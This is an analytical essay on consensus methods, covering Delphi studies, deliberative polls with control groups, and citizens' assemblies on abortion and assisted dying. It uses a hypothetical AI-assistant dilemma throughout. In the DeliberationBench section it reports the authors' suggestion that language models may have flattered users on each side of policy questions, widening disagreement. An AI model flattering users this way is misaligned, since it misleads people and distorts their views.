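Barrios and colleagues describe falling support below the line as falling consensus. That is right for an item that drops from 70 to 60 percent, because the panel has become more evenly divided. But when an item drops from 40 to 30 percent, consensus has grown, because more of the panel now agrees that the item is *not* relevant. The experts had also been told to keep the final list as short as possible, and Barrios and colleagues suggest that this encouraged them to drop items with weak support. Without that instruction, panelists might have responded differently to items with 60 or 70 percent support.

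Changing answers more also doesn't mean improving them more. In *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*, Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023) count a change as "virtuous" only if it brings someone closer to the correct answer. They varied how many other people's opinions a forecaster saw. Forecasters changed their minds least often in medium-sized groups, but group size had no effect on how much they improved.

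### Whose answers panelists see

Medical researchers have run randomized trials inside real Delphi studies whose questions have no correct answer. When trials of treatments for the same disease measure different outcomes, their results are hard to compare, so researchers ask patients and health professionals to agree on a "core outcome set", a minimum list of outcomes that every such trial should report. Deciding whether survival matters more than being able to eat normally is partly a value judgment, so these Delphis resemble moral panels more closely than Delphis on almanac questions do.

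Brookes, Macefield and colleagues (2016), in *Three nested randomized controlled trials of peer-only or multiple stakeholder group feedback*, ran a randomized trial within each of three Delphis about surgery. Two Delphis were about which outcomes trials should measure, and the third was about what surgeons should tell patients with esophageal cancer. Participants rated each item from 1 (not essential) to 9 (absolutely essential). Before the second round, a randomly chosen half saw only how their own group had answered, while the rest saw separate results for patients and professionals. Everyone also saw their own first-round scores.

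At the end, a group kept an item if at least 70 percent of its members rated it 7 or higher and fewer than 15 percent rated it 3 or lower. The table shows the share of items that patients and professionals either both kept or both dropped.

| Surgery | People who finished | Agreement after seeing own group only | Agreement after seeing both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorectal cancer | 86 patients, 78 professionals | 65% | 74% |
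| Breast reconstruction | 190 patients, 69 professionals | 82% | 94% |
| Esophageal cancer | 145 patients, 107 professionals | 65% | 78% |

People who saw feedback from both groups did not change their scores more often, or by more, than people who saw feedback only from their own group. In most cases, participants changed about half of their scores whichever feedback they saw. As in Meijering and Tobi's experiment, the kind of feedback seems to have affected the direction of the changes but not their number.

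The extra agreement was mostly about which items to drop. In the colorectal study, patients and professionals both kept ten items whichever feedback they saw, but the number that both dropped rose from 20 to 24 when they saw feedback from both groups. Seeing that the other group has little interest in an item may make it easier to give up. The two percentages in the table for the esophageal study aren't quite comparable, because people who saw both groups' feedback rated a longer list. But on the 29 items that everyone rated, the average gap between patients' and professionals' scores was 0.23 points among those who saw both groups' feedback, compared with 0.40 among the others.

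Brookes and colleagues also report that the spread of scores, with patients and professionals pooled, fell further among people who saw feedback from both groups. This is misleading for the colorectal study, where the standard deviation ended at 1.73 in both arms. It fell further among those who saw both groups' feedback only because it started higher, at 2.25 compared with 2.07. The esophageal study gives better evidence because its two arms started close together, at 1.81 and 1.88. The standard deviation ended at 1.37 for those who saw both groups' feedback and 1.69 for those who did not.

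Individual items are harder to explain. Patients in the colorectal study had rated passing blood as more important than professionals had. Of those who saw the professionals' lower scores, 55 percent then rated it essential, compared with 79 percent of those who saw only other patients' scores. Patients had rated the number of lymph nodes removed as less important than professionals had, yet those who saw the professionals' higher scores were also less likely to rate it essential, 56 percent compared with 74. The first result fits conformity or deference to doctors, but the second does not. Each arm had only about 43 patients, and with 46 items some odd differences will appear by chance, so the blood item alone is not enough to support a theory of deference.

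Another trial found no benefit from showing panelists both groups' ratings. In *A randomised trial comparing three Delphi feedback strategies*, by MacLennan, Kirkham and colleagues, 118 patients and 56 professionals rated 79 outcomes of prostate cancer treatment. Panelists saw ratings from their own group only, from both groups separately, or from both groups combined into one distribution. Patients and professionals already agreed on 84 to 91 percent of the outcomes in the first round, so there was little disagreement for feedback to reduce. Brookes and colleagues likewise found that scores differed between the two kinds of feedback on more items in the cancer studies, where patients and professionals had started further apart.

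Participants in the prostate study could also explain why they had changed a score, and 110 did. Of these, 51 percent mentioned having time to reflect, and 33 percent mentioned other people's scores. Fish and colleagues (2020) collected 2,298 reasons in three other health Delphi studies. Time to reflect was again the most common, with 482 mentions, followed by "vicarious thinking" (considering someone else's point of view), with 424. About two thirds of the vicarious thinking came from seeing others' scores.

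These explanations suggest that much of the change between rounds is not social. But people don't always know why they changed their minds, and it is more flattering to credit reflection than to admit being swayed by the majority. A control group that rated everything twice without feedback would show how much reflection alone changes answers, but none of these trials had one.

Separate feedback can help a convener with a split panel even if it doesn't bring the panelists closer together. Suppose the seven panelists who favor secrecy are all elderly and the five who favor telling all have elderly parents. The first group's ratings are 6, 7, 8, 8, 9, 9 and 10, with a median of 8, and the second group's are 1, 2, 2, 3 and 3, with a median of 2. Combined feedback would show a median of 6.5, which describes neither group, while separate feedback would show both groups where they disagree.

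### Agreement without a change of mind

A panel can also appear to converge because some members have left. According to Brookes and colleagues, the 2005 experiment by Rowe, Wright and McColl suggests that people with minority opinions are more likely to drop out. A panelist who reads in every round that most of the others disagree with her may stop seeing the point of replying.

Suppose the panelist at 1 and one of the panelists at 2 do not return the second questionnaire, and nobody else changes their rating. Support for secrecy rises from seven of twelve panelists, or 58 percent, to seven of ten, or 70 percent. The mean rises from 5.67 to 6.5, and the standard deviation falls from 3.1 to 2.7. No one has changed their mind, but it looks as though discussion at a distance has narrowed the disagreement and moved the panel further in the direction it already leaned. If a third dissenter leaves,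 support for secrecy reaches 78 percent.

Losing two of twelve panelists, or 17 percent, is common. In the three surgery studies, 11 to 26 percent of participants dropped out between rounds. But if two of the twelve left at random, there would be only about a 15 percent chance that both came from the smaller camp, so a convener who loses two panelists from that camp should ask them why they left.

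MacLennan and colleagues compared the average first-round scores of people who dropped out with those of people who stayed, and found little difference (6.0 and 5.8). This is only partly reassuring, because someone who rates survival low and continence high can have the same average as someone who does the reverse. The comparison would therefore miss people who left because they disagreed about which outcomes matter. A better check would measure how far each person who left had been from the majority on each item.

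A convener can easily correct for this by comparing the two rounds using only the people who completed both, as Barrios and colleagues did. In the example, agreement among the ten who stayed was 70 percent in both rounds, so the apparent rise came from people dropping out. She should also report the result with each missing panelist counted at their last known rating, which here brings agreement back to 58 percent.

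Agreement is easier to produce by choosing the threshold, because nobody has to leave. Barrios and colleagues cite systematic reviews by Diamond and co-authors (2014) and Foth and co-authors (2016), which found that Delphi studies had accepted anything from 50 to 97 percent as consensus. The median was 75 percent, and many studies did not set a figure in advance. At 50 percent, the original 7 to 5 split would already count as consensus. The ten remaining panelists fall short of 75 percent, but a convener who saw the results first could set the threshold at two thirds and declare consensus.

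Even a threshold fixed in advance can hide a split if it counts only the ratings on one side. The rule in the surgery studies is better because it also limits how many people may rate an item very low. For the hidden diagnosis, it would require at least 70 percent of the panel to rate secrecy 7 or higher and fewer than 15 percent to rate it 3 or lower. After two dissenters leave, the figures are 60 percent and 30 percent, so the panel meets neither requirement. The rule also needs to stay the same between rounds. Brookes and colleagues used 50 percent for the first round and 70 percent for the second, which was reasonable for shortening a list but makes it hard to compare agreement before and after feedback.

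Barrios and colleagues recommend 75 percent because support tended to grow above that level and shrink below it. But if support grows because panelists see that it is already high, that growth is a poor reason to trust the verdict. The share who agreed before anyone saw the percentages is more informative, and Barrios and colleagues suggest checking whether a consensus was there from the start.

### Delphis that do not seek agreement

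Murray Turoff proposed the policy Delphi in 1970 for questions on which informed people disagree. The organizers choose panelists with opposing views and try to bring out the best case for each option, but whoever commissioned the study makes the decision. Panelists typically rate each option's desirability and feasibility separately, and say how important each argument is and how much they trust it.

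Rating desirability and feasibility separately can show what panelists actually disagree about. Those who gave the hidden diagnosis an 8 might think it desirable for the daughter to know, but not feasible for an assistant to tell her without losing the father's trust. If so, the two camps disagree about what assistants can do, and a design in which the assistant urges the father to speak to her might satisfy most of them. If they think telling her would be undesirable even if it could be done without harm, the disagreement is about privacy itself, and a further round is unlikely to settle it.

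European researchers developed the ethical Delphi in the 2000s, mainly for disputes about biotechnology in food and farming. It keeps the anonymous rounds but asks panelists to identify ethical considerations and respond to one another's arguments. The result is a summary of the issues and of where opinion divides. A convener could use an ethical Delphi before writing the case she puts to a larger panel, since the panelists may raise a consideration she had left out, such as a hereditary disease. It is a poor substitute for a survey, because a few experts exchanging arguments cannot show how common each view is.

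Even a conventional Delphi can end in disagreement without having failed. Rowe and Wright advise stopping when answers become stable, usually after about three rounds. They write that holding more rounds "in the hope of forcing consensus" would be a mistake if panelists have solid grounds for different answers.

The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") allows panelists more contact with one another than Delphi does. Researchers use it mainly to collect experts' estimates of uncertain quantities. Each expert studies the question and gives a private estimate, usually with a lower and an upper bound. The experts then see one another's anonymous estimates and discuss the differences, with a facilitator who does not press them to agree. Each gives a second private estimate, and the organizers combine these mathematically.

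Discussion between rounds of private estimates lets panelists clear up misunderstandings quickly. If they have pictured different diseases, they can discover this in a minute, while questionnaires might take two rounds to reveal it. It is unclear whether discussion makes the final answers more accurate. Rowe and Wright compare Delphi with the nominal group technique, an older method that also puts discussion between private judgments. Some studies found the nominal group technique more accurate, one favored Delphi, and others found no notable difference. Rowe and Wright suspect that discussion may give talkative or eloquent members back some of the influence that Delphi was meant to take away.

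Combining the final estimates makes sense when everyone is estimating the same quantity, such as how many birds will nest on an island next spring. Averaging the twelve ratings of the hidden diagnosis would only hide the split. A convener using the protocol for a moral question should keep the two private ratings and the discussion, but publish the second ratings as a distribution instead of combining them.

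## Deliberative polls with control groups

Some people change their answers when they rate a case a second time, so an organizer who surveys participants before and after a weekend of discussion can't attribute the whole change to the weekend. The usual remedy is a control group that answers both surveys but doesn't attend. The change among participants minus the change in the control group is called the difference in differences. If the standard deviation of participants' ratings falls from 3.1 to 2.7 and that of the control group's falls from 3.1 to 3.0, the weekend accounts for 0.3 of the 0.4-point narrowing among participants.

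The largest study of whether deliberative polls distort opinion does not compare participants with control groups, but later research gives a rough idea of how much that comparison would have changed its results.

### Twenty-one polls

*Deliberative Distortions?* (Luskin, Sood and colleagues, 2022) combines 21 deliberative polls from Britain, the United States, Australia, China, Bulgaria and the European Union, on subjects ranging from crime to electricity supply. The 5,736 participants sat in 372 small groups. Luskin and colleagues compared each group's opinions on each survey issue before and after the event, for a total of 2,601 comparisons.

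They measured three distortions: homogenization by the fall in a group's standard deviation, polarization by how far its average moved toward the nearer end of the scale, and domination by how far its average moved toward the initial average of its advantaged members. A negative value means a change in the opposite direction. They tried four definitions of advantage: being a man, having above-median education, having above-median income, and meeting all three criteria.

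Suppose the twelve panelists discuss the hidden diagnosis, and their standard deviation falls from 3.1 to 2.8 while their mean falls from 5.67 to 5.2. Homogenization is 0.3 points. Polarization is −0.47, because the mean has moved toward the middle of the scale. If the men's ratings averaged 7 at the start, domination by men is also −0.47, because the panel's mean has moved away from theirs.

Luskin and colleagues reasoned that social pressure should produce all three distortions most of the time, while an open-minded weighing of arguments should produce each only about half the time, because it would correct two kinds of error. Some people hold overly extreme views because they hear only one side, and others stay near the middle because they have never thought about the issue.

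The table shows the results, converted to a scale from 0 to 10.

| Distortion | Share of cases in which it occurred | Average size in points |
|---|---|---|
| Homogenization | 59.5% | 0.13 |
| Polarization | 45.4% | −0.22 |
| Domination by men | 46.4% | 0.08 |
| Domination by the better educated | 44.7% | −0.13 |
| Domination by people with higher incomes | 48.5% | 0.00 |
| Domination by people with all three advantages | 46.6% | −0.15 |

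Only homogenization occurred in more than half of the cases, and the effect was slight. On the hidden-diagnosis panel, a typical amount of homogenization would reduce the standard deviation from 3.1 to 3.0.

The averages are small because changes in opposite directions mostly cancel out across 2,601 cases. Individual answers changed by about 2 points on average, and a group's average changed by 0.9 points in one direction or the other. A convener with only one panel can't rely on this canceling, because her panel could easily move most of a point toward either end of the scale. A little under half of the groups became more polarized.

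The results on domination are encouraging, since the advantaged and the disadvantaged moved toward each other. Less educated members moved 0.23 points toward the better educated members' initial average, and the better educated moved 0.57 points toward the less educated. Some of this movement would have happened without discussion, because in a group of about 15 the initial gap between the two is partly due to chance and tends to shrink when members answer again.

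The three measures would also miss a distortion that affected every group in the same way. If a slanted briefing pushed everyone one point toward telling the daughter, groups that already favored telling would polarize and groups that favored secrecy would moderate. Across many groups, these effects would roughly cancel out, so the poll would look undistorted.

Fishkin invented the deliberative poll, and Luskin has worked on such polls with him since the 1990s. Both are among the study's four authors, so the method's developers were testing it themselves. The polls they used are also not a random sample of all those held. But the data are public, so others can check the analysis.

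Luskin and colleagues accept that other kinds of deliberation sometimes produce strong distortions. They give three reasons why theirs does not: participants don't have to reach a joint decision, moderators discourage them from announcing which policy they prefer, and organizers assign them to groups at random. The first reason fits the experiments on juries and like-minded groups, where requiring a joint verdict seemed to make social pressure worse. But all 21 polls shared these features, so comparing them can't show which one matters.

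### What happens when nobody deliberates

*Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) examines two online deliberative polls with large control groups, both run by Stanford with Meta. The first, in 2022, was about harassment in virtual spaces and had 6,342 participants in 32 countries. The second, in 2023, was about AI chatbots and had 1,529 participants in four countries. The control groups, with 6,101 and 1,094 members, received no briefing and only filled in the two surveys.

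Opinions in the control groups narrowed on almost every question. The table gives changes in variance, which is the square of the standard deviation.

| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on which the control group narrowed | 97% | 98% |
| Questions on which participants narrowed | 61% | 91% |
| Median change in variance, control group | −6.8% | −5.8% |
| Median change in variance, participants | −4.0% | −9.3% |

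Disagreement among participants narrowed on most questions in both years. Compared with control groups that only answered a survey twice, it typically narrowed less in 2022 and slightly more in 2023. Without the control groups, an organizer would have credited deliberation with the narrowing in both years. The effect of deliberation also varied much more from question to question, and in 2022 participants ended up further apart than they began on 39 percent of the questions.

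If variance falls by 6 or 7 percent, the standard deviation falls by about 3 percent, or 0.1 points if it starts at 3. The average homogenization in the 21 polls was 0.13 points, so most of it may have come from asking people twice. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Luskin and colleagues measured the spread within small groups and often combined several questions, while Goyal and colleagues measured it across all respondents on single questions.

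Goyal and colleagues also measured how often respondents' ratings changed order relative to one another, which they call opinion mixing. For every pair of respondents, they checked whether the person with the higher rating in the first survey also had the higher rating in the second. In 2022, about 65 percent of pairs kept their order in the control group, compared with 62 percent among participants. In 2023, the figures were 69 and 66 percent. The differences were small but appeared on 97 percent of the questions in the 2022 poll and 93 percent in the 2023 poll.

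Some researchers argue that people who merely drift toward the average keep the same ranking relative to one another, so changes in ranking suggest that participants reconsidered their views. This would be convincing if everyone had met in one group, but participants met in hundreds of small groups. Suppose one panelist starts at 6 in a group with a mean of 2, and another starts at 5 in a group with a mean of 9. If each moves halfway to her own group's mean, the first ends at 4 and the second at 7, so conformity alone can reverse their ranking. Measuring changes in ranking within each small group would avoid this problem.

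### America in One Room

The best-known deliberative poll with a control group is America in One Room. In 2019, 523 registered voters from around the United States spent a long weekend discussing five major national issues, while a control group answered the same survey questions without attending. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) report in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* that Democrats and Republicans moved closer together on policy and that participants became much less hostile to the other party.

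Two parties' average ratings can move closer together without any fall in the overall spread of ratings. Suppose two Democrats rate a proposal 2 and 4 and two Republicans rate it 6 and 8. The gap between the parties' averages is 4 points. After the weekend, the Democrats rate it 2 and 6 and the Republicans 4 and 8. The gap has fallen to 2 points, but the group as a whole is as divided as before, because the four ratings are still 2, 4, 6 and 8.

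This could greatly help a country with hostile parties. It may also help a moral panel, since members who no longer divide along familiar lines might find it easier to listen to each other, but the convener still has the same split to report.

A later article, *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, compares participants with the control group about a year after the weekend. The two groups differed significantly in their voting intentions and actual voting behavior. The article attributes this to deliberation making participants more engaged in politics, although people who accept such an invitation may already have been more inclined to become engaged. The findings also concern voting, so they don't show whether the parties' views on particular policies were still closer a year later.

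### Briefing or discussion?

Comparing participants with a control group that stays at home can measure the effect of the whole event, but it can't separate the effect of the briefing from that of the discussion.

*Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects* (Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues, 2010) reports an experiment designed to separate these influences. Participants in a deliberative poll in the area around New Haven, Connecticut, discussed whether to expand the local airport and whether neighboring towns should share revenue. A randomly chosen half discussed revenue sharing first, and the rest discussed the airport first. Halfway through, everyone had received the same invitation and the same briefing on both issues, but only half had discussed revenue sharing. Any difference between the halves on that issue should therefore come from the formal discussion.

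The discussion itself caused most of the change in opinion on revenue sharing, according to *Disaggregating the Effects of Deliberation on Policy Attitudes in the United States*, a summary by J-PAL, a research center that promotes randomized trials. The discussion had less effect on views about the airport, probably because residents had already heard and talked a lot about it. J-PAL adds that other deliberative polls have also changed opinion more on less prominent issues.

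If this holds for moral questions, discussion should move panelists more on the hidden diagnosis than on abortion, because few people have considered what an assistant owes its user's daughter, while most have heard the main arguments about abortion many times. But the evidence is limited. The experiment covered only two issues and, as J-PAL reports, had 133 participants out of 1,032 people interviewed. It also looked at which way opinion moved, not how widely it was spread.

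Sandefur, Birdsall, Fishkin and Moyo (2022) also ran experiments that tested the parts of a deliberative poll separately. Fishkin co-authored both studies, so neither is an outside test of his method.

### Random seats at a town hall

Kevin Esterling, Archon Fung and Taeku Lee studied a different kind of event. On 26 June 2010, the American organization AmericaSpeaks brought nearly 3,000 people together in 19 cities to discuss how to reduce the federal deficit. Participants read balanced background material and spent the day at tables of about ten, each with a moderator who made sure everyone could speak. They privately rated six proposals, such as cutting defense spending or raising taxes on the rich, when they arrived and again before they left.

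The organizers assigned seats at random within each city, so some tables happened to be more conservative than others. Everyone received the same material, so if people at conservative tables ended up to the right of similar people at liberal tables, their tablemates were very probably the cause. Measuring tablemates' influence therefore doesn't require a separate control group.

Participants moved toward the views of their tablemates. The effect was large and about the same for liberals, moderates and conservatives. Members of a table also tended to shift together on particular proposals for reasons unrelated to ideology.

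Esterling and his co-authors found no polarization, but they were testing for something more specific than the group polarization that Sunstein and Isenberg studied. Conservatives did not move especially strongly to the right when they sat with other conservatives, nor did liberals move especially strongly to the left when they sat with other liberals. A conservative at a conservative table still tended to end up further to the right than she would have at a mixed one.

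They also argue that participants weren't conforming, because they filled in the last survey privately and had no reason to show it to anyone. But private answers don't rule out deference. Tables with more conservatives also heard more conservative arguments, so random seating can't separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of the number of conservatives.

Participants who thought their discussion was well informed were the most likely to accept policies that went against their original leanings, which suggests that argument played a part. But they may have thought well of the discussion because it had changed their minds.

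A panel of twelve is about the size of one discussion table in a deliberative poll, so its final verdict may depend a good deal on which people the convener happened to draw.

### Do justified arguments move people more?

If reasons change minds, opinion should move further in groups whose members justify their claims, and researchers can check this with transcripts. Gerber and colleagues (2014) did so for 13 small groups at EuroPolis, a deliberative poll with participants from across the European Union. According to Goyal and colleagues, Gerber's team found that statements backed by reasons led to more opinion change. Westwood (2015), also using transcripts, came to a similar conclusion.

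Goyal and colleagues studied Shaping Our Future, a 2021 online deliberative poll in which 617 people connected with 38 American colleges and universities discussed political reform, climate and the economy. Language models rated 6,232 of the participants' statements on whether the speaker supported the proposal under discussion, whether she backed up her point, and whether she added anything new. The researchers then checked which of these ratings predicted how far a group's average opinion moved.

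The best predictor of movement toward a proposal was how much support people had expressed for it. Groups that scored one point higher on expressed support, rated from 0 to 2, moved about 1.6 points further toward the proposal on a scale from 0 to 10. Members who said nothing about a proposal, 28 percent on average, moved in the same way, by about 1.2 points. Conformity would also produce this result, because groups that voice more support usually contain more supporters.

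The effect of justification is harder to explain by the number of supporters. The more often speakers backed up their points, the more strongly the support they expressed predicted the group's shift. When the average justification score was one point higher on its five-point scale, the 1.6 points rose to about 2.1. The increase was even larger among silent members.

The novelty of participants' statements made no detectable difference. This is a problem for persuasive-arguments theory, which relies on new arguments. But the study counted a statement as novel if it was new to the discussion, even though everyone present may already have known the argument. Goyal and colleagues also warn that their measure of novelty may be flawed.

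The measure of justification is also rather generous, because the models scored whether a statement included "examples or anecdotes to support the speaker's point". A moving story about one neglected daughter and a careful comparison of cases would both get high scores. The results therefore suggest that people respond to more than the number of supporters, but not that they respond to *good* reasons.

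Nobody assigned the arguments at random, either. Participants already persuaded by the briefing may have spoken up for a proposal more often and justified it better. Looking only at members who stayed silent reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because those members had read the same briefing. The poll also had no control group.

### Talking to a language model instead

In all of these studies, participants heard arguments from people whose opinions they could see or guess. A conversation with a language model supplies arguments without a group of peers, so comparing it with a deliberative poll might show what effect the peers have.

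Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) made such a comparison in *DeliberationBench*, though for a different purpose. They wanted a standard for judging whether a model's influence on its users is acceptable. People disagree about which way a model should move opinion on taxes or climate policy, but they might agree that a deliberative poll is a fair way to change minds. If conversations with a model move opinion in the same direction as a deliberative poll does, that is some reason to regard the model's influence as benign.

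They took 65 proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023: America in One Room, two later polls in the same series, on climate and democratic reform, and the American part of the 2023 Meta poll. The proposals ranged from a wealth tax to whether chatbots should be as humanlike as possible. They then recruited 4,088 Americans through Prolific, a website where people take part in paid studies.

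Each participant rated the proposals on one of twelve topics from 0 to 10 and then chatted with one of six language models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. A randomly chosen three quarters discussed the same topic, while the control group chatted about travel. Everyone then rated the proposals again. Conversations about policy lasted ten minutes on average, and the models had no instruction to persuade anyone.

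About 44 percent of those who discussed policy reported that the conversation had changed their views. Their ratings moved by an average of 0.94 points on the proposals from the America in One Room series and 1.30 points on the chatbot proposals. Proposals that had gained support in the deliberative polls also tended to gain support after the conversations. This association was statistically significant for both sets of proposals and did not appear among people who had chatted about travel. The six models had very similar effects, even though participants rated some as much more accurate and enjoyable than others.

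The effects on disagreement were quite different.

| | Deliberative polls | Conversations with a model |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of change in average opinion | The standard for comparison | Tended to match the polls |
| Change in standard deviation | −0.13 | +0.11 (America in One Room series), +0.10 (chatbots) |
| Change in the gap between Democrats and Republicans | −0.31 | +0.03 (not significant) |

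One possible interpretation is that arguments move average opinion, while contact with other people narrows the spread. A participant who discusses a wealth tax with a model can learn the main considerations for and against it, much as she would at a deliberative poll. But she doesn't hear from a neighbor who would have to pay the tax, or find out that most of her group disagrees with her. On this view, a convener who wanted better-informed panelists could have them each talk to a model separately, without narrowing the range of their views.

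The study wasn't designed to test this idea, and several other explanations are possible. The polls recruited people to spend hours or days with briefing materials, experts and small groups, while the Prolific participants had a ten-minute chat. The conversations also took place years after some of the polls. Hewitt and colleagues left out subjects such as immigration because the relevant facts had changed too much, but people may have come to see the remaining issues differently.

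Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have flattered their users. If an opponent and a supporter of the wealth tax are each told they have a good point, both may become more confident and move further apart. In that case, the spread rose mainly because opponents and supporters heard different arguments, not because they had no peers to talk to. A model that gave everyone the same balanced arguments might narrow disagreement as much as a deliberative poll does.

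The rise in spread is also uncertain. Hewitt and colleagues found a statistically significant rise when they compared ratings before and after the conversations, but the difference from the control group was not significant (p = 0.07). If discussing policy had the same effect on the spread as discussing travel, a difference at least this large would turn up about 7 percent of the time.

The fall of 0.13 in the polls is also a simple before-and-after comparison. If the control groups in the Meta polls are a reasonable guide, asking people twice could account for about 0.1 of it, which would leave very little to attribute to peers. The fall in the partisan gap is better evidence that the polls did something the conversations did not, because individual wavering largely cancels out when averaged across a whole party. However, Hewitt and colleagues had not planned that comparison in advance.

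A fairer test would draw everyone from one sample and randomly assign them to join a small group, read a small group's transcript, talk to a model, or only answer the questions twice. The transcript readers would be the most informative because they would receive the same arguments as the group, but nobody in the group would know what they thought. If their opinions converged as much as the group's did, being in the room would not be necessary for convergence.

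## Citizens' assemblies and juries on moral questions

A citizens' assembly has to make a recommendation, which a government may act on, whereas a deliberative poll ends with a final questionnaire. Assemblies therefore show what a divided panel does when a real decision depends on it. They are less useful for explaining why members change their minds, because they almost never have a control group.

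Ireland, France and England have each asked randomly selected citizens to consider a question about life and death. A convener would want to know what the members thought before they met, whether they voted in private, and whether they were less divided at the end.

### Abortion in Ireland

Irish voters added the Eighth Amendment to their constitution in 1983 (Carolan, 2017, *Considering the First Phase of Ireland’s Citizen Assembly*). The amendment acknowledged the right to life of the unborn, "with due regard to the equal right to life of the mother", and kept almost all abortions illegal.

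In 2016 Ireland's parliament asked a citizens' assembly what to do about the Eighth Amendment, which restricted abortion. A polling company recruited 99 members to match the electorate in age, sex, class and region, and Mary Laffoy, a Supreme Court judge, chaired the meetings. The assembly spent five weekends on abortion over five months. Hot Press' *Citizens’ Assembly delivers verdict on 8th* reports that 88 members took part in the final vote, which was secret.

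Members voted on a series of questions, each of which depended on the answer to the one before. In the Citizens' Assembly's *Ballot 1*, they voted only on whether to keep the article in full, and a majority for keeping it would have ended the voting. Eighty-seven percent voted against, but this majority was less united than its size suggests, because it included both people who wanted to delete the article and people who wanted to change a few words. In a later ballot, members chose between leaving abortion law to parliament and putting a new rule on it in the constitution. Only 57 percent chose parliament, according to TheJournal.ie.

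The last ballot listed possible reasons for an abortion. For each one, members could answer that abortion should never be lawful, should be lawful up to a certain week, or should be lawful with no time limit. In the assembly's published results, 99 percent would allow abortion when the woman's life was at real and substantial risk, 89 percent after rape, 72 percent for socio-economic reasons and 64 percent without any restriction as to reasons.

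After the vote, Laffoy told members whose views had not prevailed that "we will have regard to them", according to The University Times' *Citizens’ Assembly Overwhelming Endorses Dramatic Increase in Abortion Access* (2017). The percentages show how large the minority was on each ground, which a single yes-or-no vote would have hidden.

The assembly supported broader access to abortion than the public seemed ready to accept. In October 2016, the month it first met, an Ipsos MRBI poll for the *Irish Times* found that more than half of voters wanted to repeal the amendment but allow abortion only in limited cases, such as rape. About one in five wanted access as broad as in Britain. But poll respondents had to choose one position, whereas the assembly judged each reason for abortion separately, so the difference in questions may explain part of the gap.

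On 25 May 2018, 66.4 percent of voters chose to replace the article with a sentence letting parliament regulate abortion. The assembly's similar figure of 64 percent does not show that its members had anticipated the country's view, because it came from a question about abortion without restriction as to reasons, while the referendum was about the constitution. The closest equivalent in the assembly was the first ballot, where 87 percent wanted change. Voters had also just been through a long public campaign, so they too had deliberated to some extent.

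The organizers chose members by background, not opinion, and published no count of members' views on abortion from before the first session. The final votes therefore don't show whether members started out like the rest of the public and changed their minds, or were more liberal from the beginning.

### The end of life in France

France held a larger citizens' convention between December 2022 and April 2023. Its 184 members debated for 27 days over nine sessions, according to Vie publique's *Fin de vie* (2023). The prime minister asked them whether the existing rules on care for the dying suited every situation or needed to change.

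The first vote on the principle came on 19 February, after nearly three months of debate. Le Quotidien du Médecin reports that 75 percent wanted to open access to "active assistance in dying" and 19 percent did not. In the final results, support was 75.6 percent. The split therefore hardly changed in the last six weeks, but these votes do not show how the first three months of debate affected opinion. It is also unclear how private the votes were.

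Polls from the time don't give a clear baseline either. Ifop surveys found that between about 70 percent and more than 90 percent of respondents supported legal change, depending on the wording. The convention's figure is near the lower end of that range, so it isn't evidence that deliberation won many people over to assisted dying.

The supporters also disagreed over assisted suicide, in which patients take the lethal drug themselves, and euthanasia, in which someone else gives it to them. CESE's *Convention citoyenne sur la fin de vie*, the official summary by the advisory chamber that ran the convention, says 39.9 percent wanted patients to be able to choose either. Another 28.2 percent wanted assisted suicide to be the rule and euthanasia the exception.

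The organizers had promised that the final document would keep every shade of opinion, according to Vie publique's *Convention citoyenne sur la fin de vie* (2023), and they didn't try to reduce these positions to one. Members who opposed opening any access to assisted dying made their own case in the document. They feared for vulnerable people and thought France should first make proper use of its existing law, which already allows doctors to sedate some dying patients until death. In their joint manifesto, the members compared the range of views to a color chart, Le Quotidien du Médecin reports.

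Ninety-two percent voted to adopt this report, according to CESE. If the same people took part in both votes, at least two thirds of the 24.4 percent who had not supported assisted dying approved a report that recommended it. They had presumably accepted the report as a fair account of what everyone thought. Jean-Noël Jourdan, a member of the convention, later told a parliamentary committee that 184 citizens could not possibly agree on a single position, according to the record of the Assemblée nationale.

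Parliament took more than three years to act. A government bill lapsed when President Macron dissolved the lower house in 2024, and the deputy Olivier Falorni introduced a new one in March 2025. Atlasinfo's *Fin de vie* explains that the government gave the lower house the final say because the Senate had rejected the bill three times. Deputies passed it on 15 July 2026 by 291 votes to 241, with 29 abstentions. The Constitutional Council upheld the law on 14 August with three reservations, two of them about people and institutions that refuse to take part, according to Entrevue's *Aide à mourir*. Macron signed it a few days later, but doctors could not apply it until the government issued the necessary decrees, as Boursorama's *La loi sur l'aide à mourir promulguée par le président Macron* (2026) notes.

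Patients must be adults, French or settled in France, seriously and incurably ill, suffering, and able to decide freely. VIDAL's *La proposition de loi sur l'aide à mourir définitivement adoptée* (2026) adds that they must take the drug themselves unless they are physically unable. Parliament thus chose the arrangement favored by 28.2 percent of the convention over the one favored by 39.9 percent. The deputies were also more divided than the citizens, since only 55 percent of those who voted for or against the law supported it. Opposition continues, and a spokesman for Alliance Vita, which campaigns against assisted dying, said that passing a law does not make it just.

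### Assisted dying in England

In 2023 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British research body, commissioned a citizens' jury on assisted dying, with one national survey before it and another after. *Exploring public views on assisted dying in England* (Hopkins, Ingram and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of all three, which together are the nearest thing to a direct comparison of polling with deliberation on a moral question.

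The first survey, in February and March 2024, asked 2,031 people whether assisted dying should be legal. The organizers used the answers to recruit a jury with a similar range of opinion. Thirty jurors met seven times over eight weeks, for 24 hours in all, and 28 of them voted by secret ballot on the last day, according to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Citizens' Jury* (2024).

| Should assisted dying be legal? | Public, before the jury | 28 jurors, at the start | The same jurors, at the end |
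|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree | 34% | 10 | 16 |
| Somewhat agree, or tend to agree | 35% | 7 | 4 |
| Neither, undecided or don't know | 16% | 6 | 1 |
| Somewhat disagree, or tend to disagree | 8% | 3 | 5 |
| Strongly disagree | 7% | 2 | 2 |

After eight weeks of discussion, support had risen from 17 jurors to 20, or from 61 to 71 percent, opposition had risen from five to seven, and almost no jurors were still undecided. The jurors held firmer views and were slightly more divided. If we score the answers from 1 to 5 and count everyone without a view as 3, the standard deviation rose from 1.25 to 1.40.

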